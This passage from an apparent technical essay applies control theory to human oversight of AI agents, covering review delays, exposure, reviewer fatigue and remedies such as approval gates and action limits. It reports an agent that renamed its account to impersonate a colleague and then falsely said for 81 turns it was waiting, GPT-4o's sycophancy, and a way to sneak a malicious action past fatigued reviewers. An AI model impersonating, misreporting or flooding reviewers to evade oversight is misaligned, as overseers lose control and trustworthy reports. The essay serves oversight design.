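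Even a good record could miss some of the failures described above, because they don't have to begin with a gradual slowing of recovery. An agent whose best policies are nearly tied can jump from one to another after a small change in reward, and an agent that has learned the delay can start to time its actions around it.

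## Oversight that responds later than the system acts

Developers can often estimate the delay in an oversight loop even without a record long enough to measure the loop's stability. The delay is the total time it takes to notice that the agent is going wrong, judge whether the problem is real, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect. Suppose a customer-service agent starts to pay excessive refunds. The company might need an hour to see the rise in its figures, half an hour to confirm that the refunds are wrong, 15 minutes to agree on a lower limit, and another 15 minutes to install it. The loop's delay is then two hours, even if the monitoring software runs every second.

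### Measurements from deployed agents

Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build AI agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five, but only 60 of the 86 answered this question. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The figures are more than a year old, and research prototypes in the same survey already ran many more steps.

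A ten-step limit restricts how much an agent can do before a check, but not how long the check takes. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of those in the interviews handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that stops after ten steps and waits overnight for a reviewer does very little unchecked work despite the long delay.

Overseers can be slow to notice mistakes because the evidence arrives late. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose mistakes show up only in their consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. In other cases the evidence is available but nobody uses it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the AI model Claude trace 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the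 run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run.

In 72% of these runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every error that was caught in time and can't show how often noticing an error prevents a failure.

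Public regulators face much longer delays. The EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems now take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that intermittent oversight also leaves regulators without suitable tools to monitor agents and intervene in what they do.

### Exposure is action rate times delay

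In a run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company took 98 actions in 22 minutes, which gives a usable rate of about 4.5 a minute. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The table multiplies that rate by several delays. Its last column assumes 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among nearly a million tool calls by agents on its public interface.

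| Delay before a correction | Actions taken | Irreversible actions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (a median Claude Code turn) | 3 | 0.03 |
| 30 minutes | 134 | 1.1 |
| 75 minutes (a 45-minute turn, then a 30-minute wait for review) | 334 | 2.7 |
| 24 hours | 6,415 | 51 |

The two figures come from different agents, and Claude judged which tool calls were irreversible, so the last column is only a rough guide to scale. Most irreversible actions are harmless, like an ordinary email to a customer. But the calculation is for one agent, and a company that runs a thousand copies has a thousand times the exposure.

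A plain count of actions can also mislead. Only two of the 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and the long wait afterwards did no further damage. A developer should therefore count only the actions that could do harm and weight each by how much harm it could do.

People are less often involved where exposure is likely to be high. Anthropic estimates that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

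The harm from this exposure depends on what happens to an error before a correction arrives. Some errors stay the same until someone undoes them, some cannot be undone, and some grow.

### Errors that can be undone

If the company can cancel excessive refunds at little cost, the main danger is that it corrects them badly, and the stability limits from the earlier sections apply. Let the regulated level be the amount by which the average refund exceeds what the company intended, and suppose the company keeps lowering the agent's refund limit in proportion to the last reported excess. With a delay of two hours, the gain must stay below π/4, or 0.79 per hour. Above that, the refund limit swings between too tight and too loose, and customers with good claims lose out whenever it is too tight. The refund limit doesn't oscillate at all if the gain is at most 0.18 per hour. If the agent acts in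 separate steps, the earlier limits on gain per action apply instead.

A minute saved in any of the four parts of the delay has the same effect here. Halving the hour the company spends noticing raises the highest stable gain to 1.05 per hour, and so does eliminating the half-hour it spends judging.

Often an action can be reversed only for a limited time, though. The company can cancel a refund until the customer withdraws the money. If the total delay lasts past the withdrawal, the same mistake is permanent, and a stable loop doesn't help much.

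### Harm that can't be undone

For permanent harm, oscillation is beside the point. If an agent takes r actions an hour, each with a probability q of permanent harm, and the first correction takes T hours, then the expected number of harms before that correction is

q × r × T

The gain doesn't appear in this formula, so a gentler correction doesn't change the number. The number falls only if the agent is safer, the agent acts more slowly, the delay is shorter, or a measure such as an approval gate stops the action before it happens.

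The expected number of harms does not show whether they would occur separately or together. Suppose an agent makes 134 payments before its first review. If each has an independent 1% chance of going to the wrong account, the expected number of bad payments is 1.34. If instead there is a 1% chance that the agent starts with the wrong list of accounts, the expected number is still 1.34, but either all 134 payments are bad or none are. Agents that carry a mistaken belief through a whole run are closer to the second case.

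*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, makes a stronger claim. It models irreversible events, such as a payment leaving the bank, as random jumps that take no time. A monitor that reacts to what it has seen can't act before the first jump, so in this model the probability of at least one jump is the same for every such monitor, however many sensors it has and however often it looks. If jumps come once every 1,000 hours on average, the probability over 100 hours is 9.5%. Lowering it requires making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent beforehand.

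This conclusion assumes that nothing the monitor does changes the rate of jumps. In practice, an agent may show signs of trouble before it does anything permanent, and a monitor that stops it at that point lowers the risk. The model fits best when the first bad action is also the first sign of trouble.

### Errors that grow while they wait

Some deviations grow until someone intervenes. For example, an agent may write a false statement into a shared file, and every agent that reads the file may repeat it elsewhere. Suppose such a deviation grows at rate p, so that it doubles every 0.69/p hours. With a proportional correction that arrives T hours late, the basic equation gains one term:

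e′(t) = p e(t) − k e(t − T)

The gain k has to be larger than p, since a weaker correction couldn't keep up with the growth even if it were prompt. To find the upper limit on k, we can look for a steady oscillation as before by trying λ = iω. Write θ for ωT, the angle the oscillation turns through during the delay. The real and imaginary parts then give

p = k cos θ and ω = k sin θ

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan θ = ω/p, which rearranges to

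(tan θ)/θ = 1/(pT)

Between zero and a quarter-turn, tan θ is larger than θ, so a solution exists there only if pT is less than 1. The gain must then lie between p and p/cos θ. As pT rises towards 1, θ shrinks to zero and the upper limit falls to p, so no gain works when pT is 1 or more.

Proportional correction can control a self-reinforcing deviation only if the delay is less than 1/p, which is 1.44 doubling times. If the number of false statements doubles every hour, the overseer must notice the problem, judge it and decide on a correction, and the correction must take effect, all in less than 87 minutes. The loop also needs room for error in its gain. At a delay of one doubling time, the highest gain that works is only 1.7 times the lowest, and few developers know their loop's gain that precisely.

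### What a better controller can do

A regulator can get past this limit by predicting. Like the planner with the late satiety signal, it can estimate how much the deviation has grown since the reading and allow for corrections that have not yet taken effect. During the delay, a deviation of one unit grows to exp(pT) units. If the prediction is wrong by a fraction ε, the correction leaves a deviation of ε exp(pT) units. The regulator makes progress only if this is less than the original one unit, so ε must be smaller than exp(−pT).

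The same limit holds for every linear controller. Suppose errors in the reports hide the deviation exactly. The regulator then reads zero and does nothing, so the deviation grows as exp(pt). Because the reports are T hours old, the error needed to hide it is only exp(p(t − T)). The deviation is therefore exp(pT) times as large as the error that hides it.

This error grows forever, which real errors don't. But the maximum modulus principle, a theorem about complex functions, implies that a stable loop must also amplify some steady wave of error by at least the same factor, so exp(pT) is a lower bound on the loop's peak response. This matters because a loop that amplifies a wave M times can become unstable if the regulator's model of the agent is wrong by a fraction 1/M at that frequency.

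| Delay, in doubling times | Proportional correction: highest working gain divided by lowest | Any linear controller: smallest possible peak response | Model error that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 1.19 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | none works | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | none works | 8 | 13% |

At a delay of three doubling times, a perfect model would still allow control, but a model error of 13% at the wrong frequency is enough to make even the best controller fail. The language models described in the previous section varied widely in behaviour between identical runs, so a model of an agent that is always accurate to within 13% seems unattainable. For deviations that grow, shortening the delay is likely to help more than improving the controller.

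### How much information a correction must carry

A prompt correction can still fail if it contains too little information. Suppose the deviation multiplies by m at each step, and whoever applies the correction knows only that it lies within a range of width w. By the next step the range is mw wide. A report of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best it narrows the range to mw/2^R. The range shrinks over time only if

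R > log₂ m

The control theorists Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved much more general versions of this result, which is known as the data-rate theorem. No way of encoding the reports avoids this limit. Stabilizing a deviation that doubles between reviews takes more than one bit per review, so a reviewer who can answer only "approve" or "reject" can't do it.

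Most reviewers supply less than one bit. If a reviewer approves 99% of requests, each answer carries only 0.08 bits on average, even if every answer is right. That is enough to hold a deviation that grows by less than 6% between reviews. A reviewer who approves everything supplies no information at all. (Delay doesn't change the number of bits needed, but it does mean that the deviation is larger when they arrive.)

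This sharpens W. Ross Ashby's older law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. In their application of control theory to AI agents, discussed in the first section, Wang, Yang and colleagues measure variety as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. The variety left in the outcome is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the regulator. They add that corrections need a channel with enough capacity to carry them. The data-rate theorem gives the required rate in terms of how fast the deviation grows.

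*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns Ashby's law into a test for human oversight. The variety of the human overseers, multiplied by whatever their tools add, must at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. This usefully shows that a small team can't read everything a large fleet of agents does. But it is weak as a test, because nobody knows how to count an agent's distinct behaviours and the inequality has no term for delay. A team that takes a day to respond passes as easily as one that takes a minute. The paper does list deadlines for escalating problems among the evidence an organisation should produce.

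### Stricter monitoring makes review slower

So far we have treated the delay as fixed, but it depends partly on how strict the monitor is. A stricter monitor refers more cases to people, who can handle only a limited number at a time, so the delay can grow.

Suppose one reviewer can handle μ cases an hour on average, and a monitor refers λ cases an hour at random times. (Here λ is a rate of referral, not a penalty weight or a growth rate.) Let W be the average time from referral to decision. During that time λW new cases arrive, so in the long run the queue holds λW cases on average. A new case has to wait for those and then for its own review, each of which takes 1/μ hours:

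W = (λW + 1)/μ

Solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour and receives eight, each case takes an average of half an hour to clear. At 9.5 referrals an hour the average is two hours, and at 9.9 it is ten hours. Above ten, the queue grows without limit. These averages assume that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. More regular review times would shorten the wait, but it would still rise steeply as the reviewer approached full capacity.

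A stricter monitor usually has a higher gain as well as a longer delay, and both make the loop less stable. Suppose the loop's gain per hour is a tenth of the hourly number of referrals, and the queue is the only delay. At eight referrals an hour, the gain times the delay is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is close to the limit for no oscillation. A monitor that is 19% stricter makes 9.5 referrals an hour, which raises the product to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, well past the stability limit of 1.57. A burst of violations can have the same effect without any change in the rules, since it fills the queue when a fast response matters most.

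Reviewers may also get worse as they get busier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, 83 of which should not go ahead without approval. An automated guard scores each action for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

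| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, referring every action was less safe than referring about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones got the malicious action past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the guard referred 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

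Turan stresses that these results come from a model, not a study of people. They follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which includes no rest for the reviewer, and the high miss rates are partly due to a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions. A real reviewer could become both slower and less accurate, but Turan's model includes only the loss of accuracy, and the queue model only the slowdown.

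Research on people supports the general direction of Turan's fatigue curve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve many similar requests stop reading them closely, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they would need to step in. It is a position paper and gives no fatigue curve that could replace Turan's, but it suggests that a reviewer's speed and accuracy in the first month poorly predict their performance in the second year.

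### Racing a drift to the limit

In some systems the regulator doesn't need to settle the level smoothly. It only has to stop the agent before it crosses a line. Nagaraj and Lee analyse this case with a trading agent whose borrowing creeps towards a permitted maximum. Their main condition is

detection time + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. In their example, the distance is 2 and the speed is 0.1 per second, so the monitor has 20 seconds to detect the drift and respond. It takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, but the readings are noisy, so it needs about 35 to be confident that something is wrong. Detection therefore takes 3.5 seconds, and the reaction adds 0.05 seconds. With one reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes, and the agent would cross the limit long before then.

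Almost all of the 3.5 seconds goes on collecting evidence. In their formula, the number of readings is

½ + ln(1/α)/D

where α is the tolerated level of false alarms and D measures how much each reading reveals about the violation. With α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, this comes to 35. Raising α to 0.1 would cut it to 12, and detection to 1.2 seconds. But the extra false alarms would go to the reviewers, whose queue would grow. A designer who tunes the monitor for quick noticing alone can therefore make the whole loop slower.

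Nagaraj and Lee call their condition a "Nyquist condition" because it sets a minimum rate for taking readings, like the rule that a reviewer needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a wave. It has little to do with Nyquist's stability test, which determines whether a correction comes back around the loop larger than it started. A loop can meet one requirement and fail the other. If the trading monitor corrected the agent's borrowing in proportion to each late reading, with a total delay of 3.55 seconds, it would become unstable at any gain above 0.44 per second, even though it easily meets their condition. A stable loop can also exceed the permitted maximum before it settles. Nagaraj and Lee's model avoids instability by assuming that the regulator cancels the drift completely once it reacts.

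The drift in their example has a constant speed. If a deviation instead doubles at regular intervals, the regulator has more time to respond when the monitor detects it while it is still small. A deviation at 1% of the limit takes 6.6 doublings to reach it, and one at half the limit takes a single doubling. A regulator that can stop the agent outright only has to do so before the deviation reaches the limit, so it may succeed at delays where proportional correction would fail.

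### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), except for Tuesday's entry, which comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

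| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and by Sunday the problem is clear |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions, which reduces the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
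| Tuesday 29 April | All free users have the old version again, and paid users are still waiting |

Noticing and judging took about three days from the start of the release. Deciding took a few hours at most. The first partial correction took effect that night, and the full one took about another day.

ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin. If only a tenth of them used the new version each day, the weekend of monitoring alone amounts to 100 million person-days of exposure. OpenAI could reverse the error by restoring the old model, but not the effects on people who had already acted on bad advice, so for them only the exposure matters. There is no sign that the problem grew by itself over those five days, but it might have over a longer period. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and users sometimes prefer agreeable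 answers, so a more sycophantic model could receive ratings that made the next one even more sycophantic.

The control analogy is weak in two ways. The loop made one large correction and stopped, so there was no gain to tune and no chance of oscillation. More importantly, faster readings would not have helped much. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said before the release, and so before the delay began, that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI misjudged the warning and went ahead because the test and trial results were positive.

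### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders. The firm's automated router was supposed to split each one into smaller orders and send them to the market. According to a later ruling against the firm by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the router instead sent millions of orders over 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

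Feldman's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that before that day a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once included a function that counted completed trades and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full. Knight had moved that function and never retested the old code. The router therefore couldn't detect when it had filled an order, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

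This is a case of permanent harm because Knight couldn't simply cancel its completed trades. The 212 orders led to roughly 19,000 trades each. Knight traded an average of 8.8 million shares a minute, and each minute of delay added about as much exposure as the one before. There is no sign of the doubling that would make this a self-reinforcing deviation. The firm couldn't have learned anything about its losses from stability limits, but it might have from a cap on total orders. When the SEC announced a $12 million settlement in October 2013, it said Knight had lacked adequate safeguards to limit the risks of its market access.

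The people who took 45 minutes to stop the router were like a delayed feedback loop, but the router itself was not. It regulated the number of shares bought or sold for each customer, with the number ordered as the set point. On the faulty server, the count of completed trades no longer controlled how orders were sent, so the feedback was missing rather than late. Calculating the delay margin from the router's design would not have revealed the problem.

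## Ways to keep a delayed loop stable

An independent cap on unconfirmed orders could have stopped Knight Capital's router early, without anyone having to react faster. Other remedies leave the agent free to act but change how the regulator uses its delayed information. Each has a drawback, usually a loss of speed, and each fails under some conditions.

### Setting the gain by the delay

The basic loop is stable as long as the gain times the delay is below π/2. A regulator that knows its delay can therefore use a gain of

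k = α/T

where α is a fixed number below π/2. The product kT then equals α, however long the delay is. Suppose the company that corrects excessive refunds uses α = 0.3, which is low enough to avoid oscillation. With a delay of two hours, the gain is 0.15 per hour, and the excess halves about every 2.8 hours once the correction is under way. With a delay of eight hours, the gain is 0.0375 and each halving takes about 11 hours. The response has the same shape but takes four times as long.

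*Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (Paganini, Wang and colleagues, 2003) presents a rule of this kind for the internet. The delay is the data's round-trip time. Each sending computer can measure this time itself, and divides its gain by it. The stability limit is again π/2.

This is harder when senders share a link, because N identical senders responding to the same signal have N times the gain of one sender, and neither the senders nor the link has access to N. In Paganini and colleagues' solution, each sender's gain is proportional to its own data rate, and the link divides its signal by its capacity. At equilibrium the rates add up to the capacity, so the senders' shares of the gain add up to one however many senders there are. Each sender also divides its gain by the number of congested links its data might cross. With these rules, a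 network of any shape, with any delays, provably settles after a small disturbance, but the proof doesn't cover large ones.

Several monitors over one agent can cause the same problem. Four monitors with kT = 0.5 are each stable alone, but if they all correct the same excess, the total kT is 2 and the loop is unstable. If each corrects only in proportion to its share of the agent's work, the total stays at 0.5.

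The regulator needs an up-to-date measure of the delay. While a review queue is growing, the time recently finished cases took underestimates the delay for a new case. A better estimate is the number of waiting cases divided by the number reviewers clear per hour.

A lower gain doesn't prevent permanent harm that occurs before the first correction, and it can be too weak to stop a deviation that grows on its own. With α = 0.5, the rule can't stop a deviation that doubles every hour if the delay is longer than 43 minutes.

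### A graded response instead of a cutoff

In the first section's example, an agent gathers or discards ten units a minute based on a reading that is five minutes old, and its store swings between 50 and 150. Suppose the agent instead slows in proportion as the reading approaches the set point of 100, and works at full speed only when the reading is at least B units away. The gain near the set point is then 10/B, so kT is 50/B. The swings die away if B is more than 32. To avoid oscillation, B must be at least 136, so an agent that starts with an empty store, 100 units from the set point, never reaches full speed.

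Whatever the speed and delay, the loop is stable only if the graded band on each side of the set point is at least 64% as wide as the overshoot a hard cutoff would produce. Replacing a hard cutoff with a very steep slope therefore helps little.

A graded response also leaves a lasting error, as in Meadows's heated room. If ordinary use takes one unit a minute from the store and B is 50, the store settles at 95.

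Standard internet senders have long increased their rate gradually and cut it sharply when data goes missing. Paganini, Doyle and Low, in *A Control Theoretical Look at Internet Congestion Control*, show a simulation in which the queue at a link rises and falls almost periodically under these rules. Although half the simulated traffic was uncontrolled noise, the swings were regular enough to be explained as a limit cycle in a simple model of the loop. The model also predicts that these oscillations become more common as links get faster.

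Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting an AI agent's autonomy according to an error budget, the amount of bad decision-making that an organisation will tolerate over some period. The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and less as it runs out. If unused budget carries over, it needs a cap, because too much could build up over a long period with few bad decisions.

A gradually rising penalty can still make an agent change its behavior suddenly if its best strategies are nearly tied. Gradually lowering the number of actions the agent may take per hour avoids this, because the limit applies whatever the agent prefers.

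When the harm would be permanent, a cutoff is usually better than a partial reduction, because an agent with half its usual payment allowance can still send one disastrous payment. A permission that stays revoked until a person restores it also can't cause a rapid cycle, because the level overshoots only once.

### Counting what is already on its way

In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith described a controller that allows for its own recent actions, now called the Smith predictor. It works in four steps:

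1. Take the latest reading, which shows the level as it was T ago.
2. Use a model to calculate the effect of actions that the reading doesn't yet reflect.
3. Subtract this pending effect from the shortfall in the reading.
4. Act on what is left, as if the reading were current.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, writes the corrected reading as

y − yₙ + y₀

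where y is the actual reading, yₙ is the model's output with the delay and y₀ is its output without the delay. The difference between the two model outputs is the pending effect.

Suppose a satiety signal shows 60 units when the set point is 100, and the agent has gathered 30 units since that measurement. The reading is 40 units short, but the agent has already gathered 30 of those, so it needs only 10 more. The planner from the section on satiating rewards did this calculation with meals, and the thirst neurons of mice seem to do something similar.

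If the model is right, the delay no longer affects stability. The store follows e′(t) = −k e(t), the same equation as when readings arrive without delay. When the set point changes, the store moves to the new value without overshoot, but the loop still can't respond to an outside disturbance until the disturbance reaches the sensor.

### When the model is wrong

Let m be the fraction of the pending effect that the model counts. If only the agent's actions change the level, the pending effect is e(t) − e(t − T), and the loop becomes

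e′(t) = −k [m e(t) + (1 − m) e(t − T)]

The table uses the loop that was unstable earlier, with a gain of 0.4 per minute, a five-minute delay, and a store that starts at 90.

| Share of pending intake counted | Highest point of the first swing | Stability limit for kT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 115.0 | 1.57 |
| a quarter | 108.0 | 2.70 |
| half | 103.8 | no limit |
| all | never passes 100 | no limit |

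If the model underestimates the pending intake by half, the store peaks at 103.8, dips to 98.7 and settles. Counting half of the pending intake is just enough to make this loop stable at any gain, because the immediate part of the correction is then as strong as the delayed part. But at a very high gain, the swings take a long time to die away.

The same mistake matters more for an agent that gathers at full speed until it stops. At ten units a minute, 50 units are pending, but the model includes only 25. The agent stops when the reading is 75 and the store is 125, so half of the original overshoot remains. A model that overstates the pending intake makes the agent stop early and resume later, which is usually the safer mistake.

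The predictor also has to use the right delay. Wafi derives a test that, applied to the store, guarantees stability if the gain times the error in the assumed delay is below 1. Prediction allows a faster loop, but the designer must then know the delay more accurately. At a gain of 0.4 per minute, the guarantee covers errors under 2.5 minutes. At 4 per minute, it covers only errors under 15 seconds.

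Review times vary, but the basic predictor assumes a constant delay. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* bases its estimate on the longest possible delay. An agent that counts its intake this way will count some units twice, once in the reading and once as pending, so it will tend to stop too early. A log that matches each reading to the actions it covers would remove the need to guess the delay.

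Wafi tested the predictor with a neural-network controller trained on a simulated industrial process with a sticky valve and no delay. The network's weights stayed fixed after training. Without the predictor, it controlled the process successfully only at delays below about 20 seconds. With the predictor, it followed its target about equally well at several delays, even when the process had become unstable without control. A developer may be able to add a predictor to a trained policy without retraining it. But these were short simulations, and Wafi points out that neither the training nor the predictor guarantees stability.

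### Why the basic predictor fails on growing problems

Those runs with the runaway process are surprising, because the Smith predictor can't stabilise a deviation that reinforces itself. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) explain in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* that the predictor removes the growth from the controller's input but leaves it in the system.

To see how this happens, let f(t) be what the deviation would have been without any correction, and c(t) the effect of all corrections so far. The true deviation is f(t) + c(t). The reading shows f(t − T) + c(t − T), and a perfect model replaces the old correction with the current one. The regulator therefore acts on

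f(t − T) + c(t)

The agent's estimate of the deviation accounts for its own actions during the delay T, but not for how much the problem has grown in that time. When the agent brings this estimate to zero, a deviation equal to that growth, f(t) − f(t − T), remains.

Suppose a shared file starts with one false statement, the number of false statements doubles every hour, and the regulator's reading is an hour old. Without correction, there would be 1,024 false statements after ten hours. With the predictor, there would still be 512, and the number would keep doubling while the regulator estimated that there were none.

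If nothing else changes the store, f is constant and the remaining deviation is zero. Cao and colleagues give this case as the one exception to the rule against using the predictor on systems that don't settle by themselves. But if ordinary use takes one unit a minute, f falls by five units during a five-minute delay, so the estimate is five units too high.

In a short simulation with few disturbances, the hidden growth may stay too small to notice, which could explain Wafi's results. A controller can avoid this problem by projecting the whole deviation forward, including its growth, as the better controllers in the previous section do. Cao and colleagues show that a controller can stabilise the system by estimating its full state. They apply the distinction to human movement, where vision adds a delay of 110 to 160 milliseconds. A Smith predictor might explain how the brain guides a reaching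 hand, but not how it keeps a standing body upright, because a body that starts to tip keeps tipping.

### A limit on unreviewed actions

Prediction needs a model of what the agent's actions will do. A limit on outstanding actions doesn't. The agent may have at most W actions awaiting review, and when it reaches that number it has to wait until a reviewer clears one. (W here is a number of actions, not the waiting time from the previous section.)

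If the agent can have at most W actions awaiting review, its exposure never exceeds W actions. Each action counts toward this limit for the time T that its review takes, so the agent can't average more than W/T actions per hour. With W = 20 and a 15-minute review, that is 80 an hour. If reviews start taking an hour, the maximum rate falls to 20 an hour and the exposure is still at most 20 actions. Without the limit, an agent that continued at 80 an hour would have 80 unreviewed actions.

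Internet senders limit how many data packets they send before receiving an acknowledgement. Paganini and colleagues describe this limit, called the congestion window, and note that it automatically lowers the gain as the delay rises, because the sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. In an oversight loop, an agent could similarly be limited to W actions before feedback arrives, after a delay of T hours. If each action corrects a fixed fraction of the reported error, the gain per hour is that fraction times W/T. The gain times the delay is then the fraction times W, which doesn't depend on the delay.

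The limit doesn't prevent oscillation, as the swings in the simulated internet queue show. When an agent working at full capacity with W = 20 starts an action, it hasn't yet seen the results of the previous 19 actions. By the earlier formula for separate steps, each action can then correct at most 8% of the reported error without making the loop unstable, or 1.9% without causing oscillation.

An agent can also get around a limit on the number of actions by putting a thousand deletions into one script. The designer may need to limit the amount of money spent or the number of files affected instead, and apply one shared limit to all copies of the agent. Even then, a single action can start a process that spreads by itself.

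### Approval before every action

With W = 1, the agent waits for each review before it goes on, so a 15-minute review allows four actions an hour. An approval gate also puts the review before the action takes effect, so no harmful action gets through if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A gate is therefore the natural choice for irreversible actions, but it is too slow for most others.

A compromise is to stop only the dangerous actions. Turan points out that software for building agents can already pause them, and that the hard part is deciding when. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Turan's automated guard could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping almost every safe one. Many of the actions were deliberately hard to judge, so ordinary work should be easier.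 Still, a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments above a certain size, may be more reliable than a risk score.

### Lockouts and pauses

A lockout sets a minimum time between actions and needs no reviewer. Hospitals have used lockouts for decades in patient-controlled pain relief. The patient presses a button for a small dose of an opioid, and the pump then won't give another dose for a set time. A common setting for morphine is 1 milligram with a lockout of about ten minutes, which allows at most 6 milligrams an hour.

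Morphine given into a vein can take 20 minutes to have its full effect. A patient who presses the button as often as possible may therefore have two doses still taking effect, much like an agent with W = 2. A longer lockout would reduce this overlap but leave some patients in pain.

The pump also relies on another feedback loop, because a patient who becomes drowsy usually stops pressing the button. This safeguard fails if a relative presses it for a sleeping patient. The lockout still limits the rate of dosing, but a dose that is safe for most people can be too much for some, so nurses have to monitor breathing and sedation.

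A sign of trouble triggers an automatic pause, rather than every action doing so. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures. The E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, a safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buying interest rose and prices stabilised.

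The safeguard is partly meant to prevent a self-reinforcing fall. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price drops to a set level. Those sales lower the price and can trigger more stop-loss orders. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that the pause lets new orders arrive and match the waiting stop-loss orders. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery.

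The timing fits this account, but one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The market also didn't fully recover at once. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but there were still far fewer orders available near the market price than before.

Five seconds was enough because many of the traders were computers, which respond quickly. An advisory committee to the two regulators said the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes longer pauses for larger falls, with share-index futures now stopping for ten minutes when the market has fallen 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

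A pause for an AI agent has to last longer than it takes useful information or a reviewer to arrive. It also has to stop the problem from growing. Halting trading in a contract stops its traded price from falling, but pausing the agent that wrote a false statement doesn't stop other agents from copying it, so the developer would also have to lock the shared file.

### A fast check inside a slower review

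Two levels of regulation can combine speed with good judgement. A fast, simple automatic check keeps the agent within a limit, and a slower, better-informed review adjusts the limit. Wang, Yang and colleagues trace this design to Ashby, who called it ultrastability. In Ashby's version, the slow loop revises the limits when the fast loop repeatedly fails to keep the system within them.

The review has to be clearly slower than the check. Suppose the check moves an agent's violation rate towards the current limit with a time constant of one hour. Each review measures how far the rate is above the target and lowers the limit by that amount. The agent starts at 10 violations an hour above the target.

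| Time between reviews | Excess at the next review | Furthest the rate falls below the target |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 1 hour | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 |

After six minutes, the check has hardly begun to act on the new limit, so the reviewer still sees an excess of 9, concludes that the limit is too loose, and lowers it by another 9. With three hours between reviews, the reviewer sees nearly the whole effect of each change. The loop gets within half a violation of the target in three hours, compared with more than five hours when reviews are six minutes apart.

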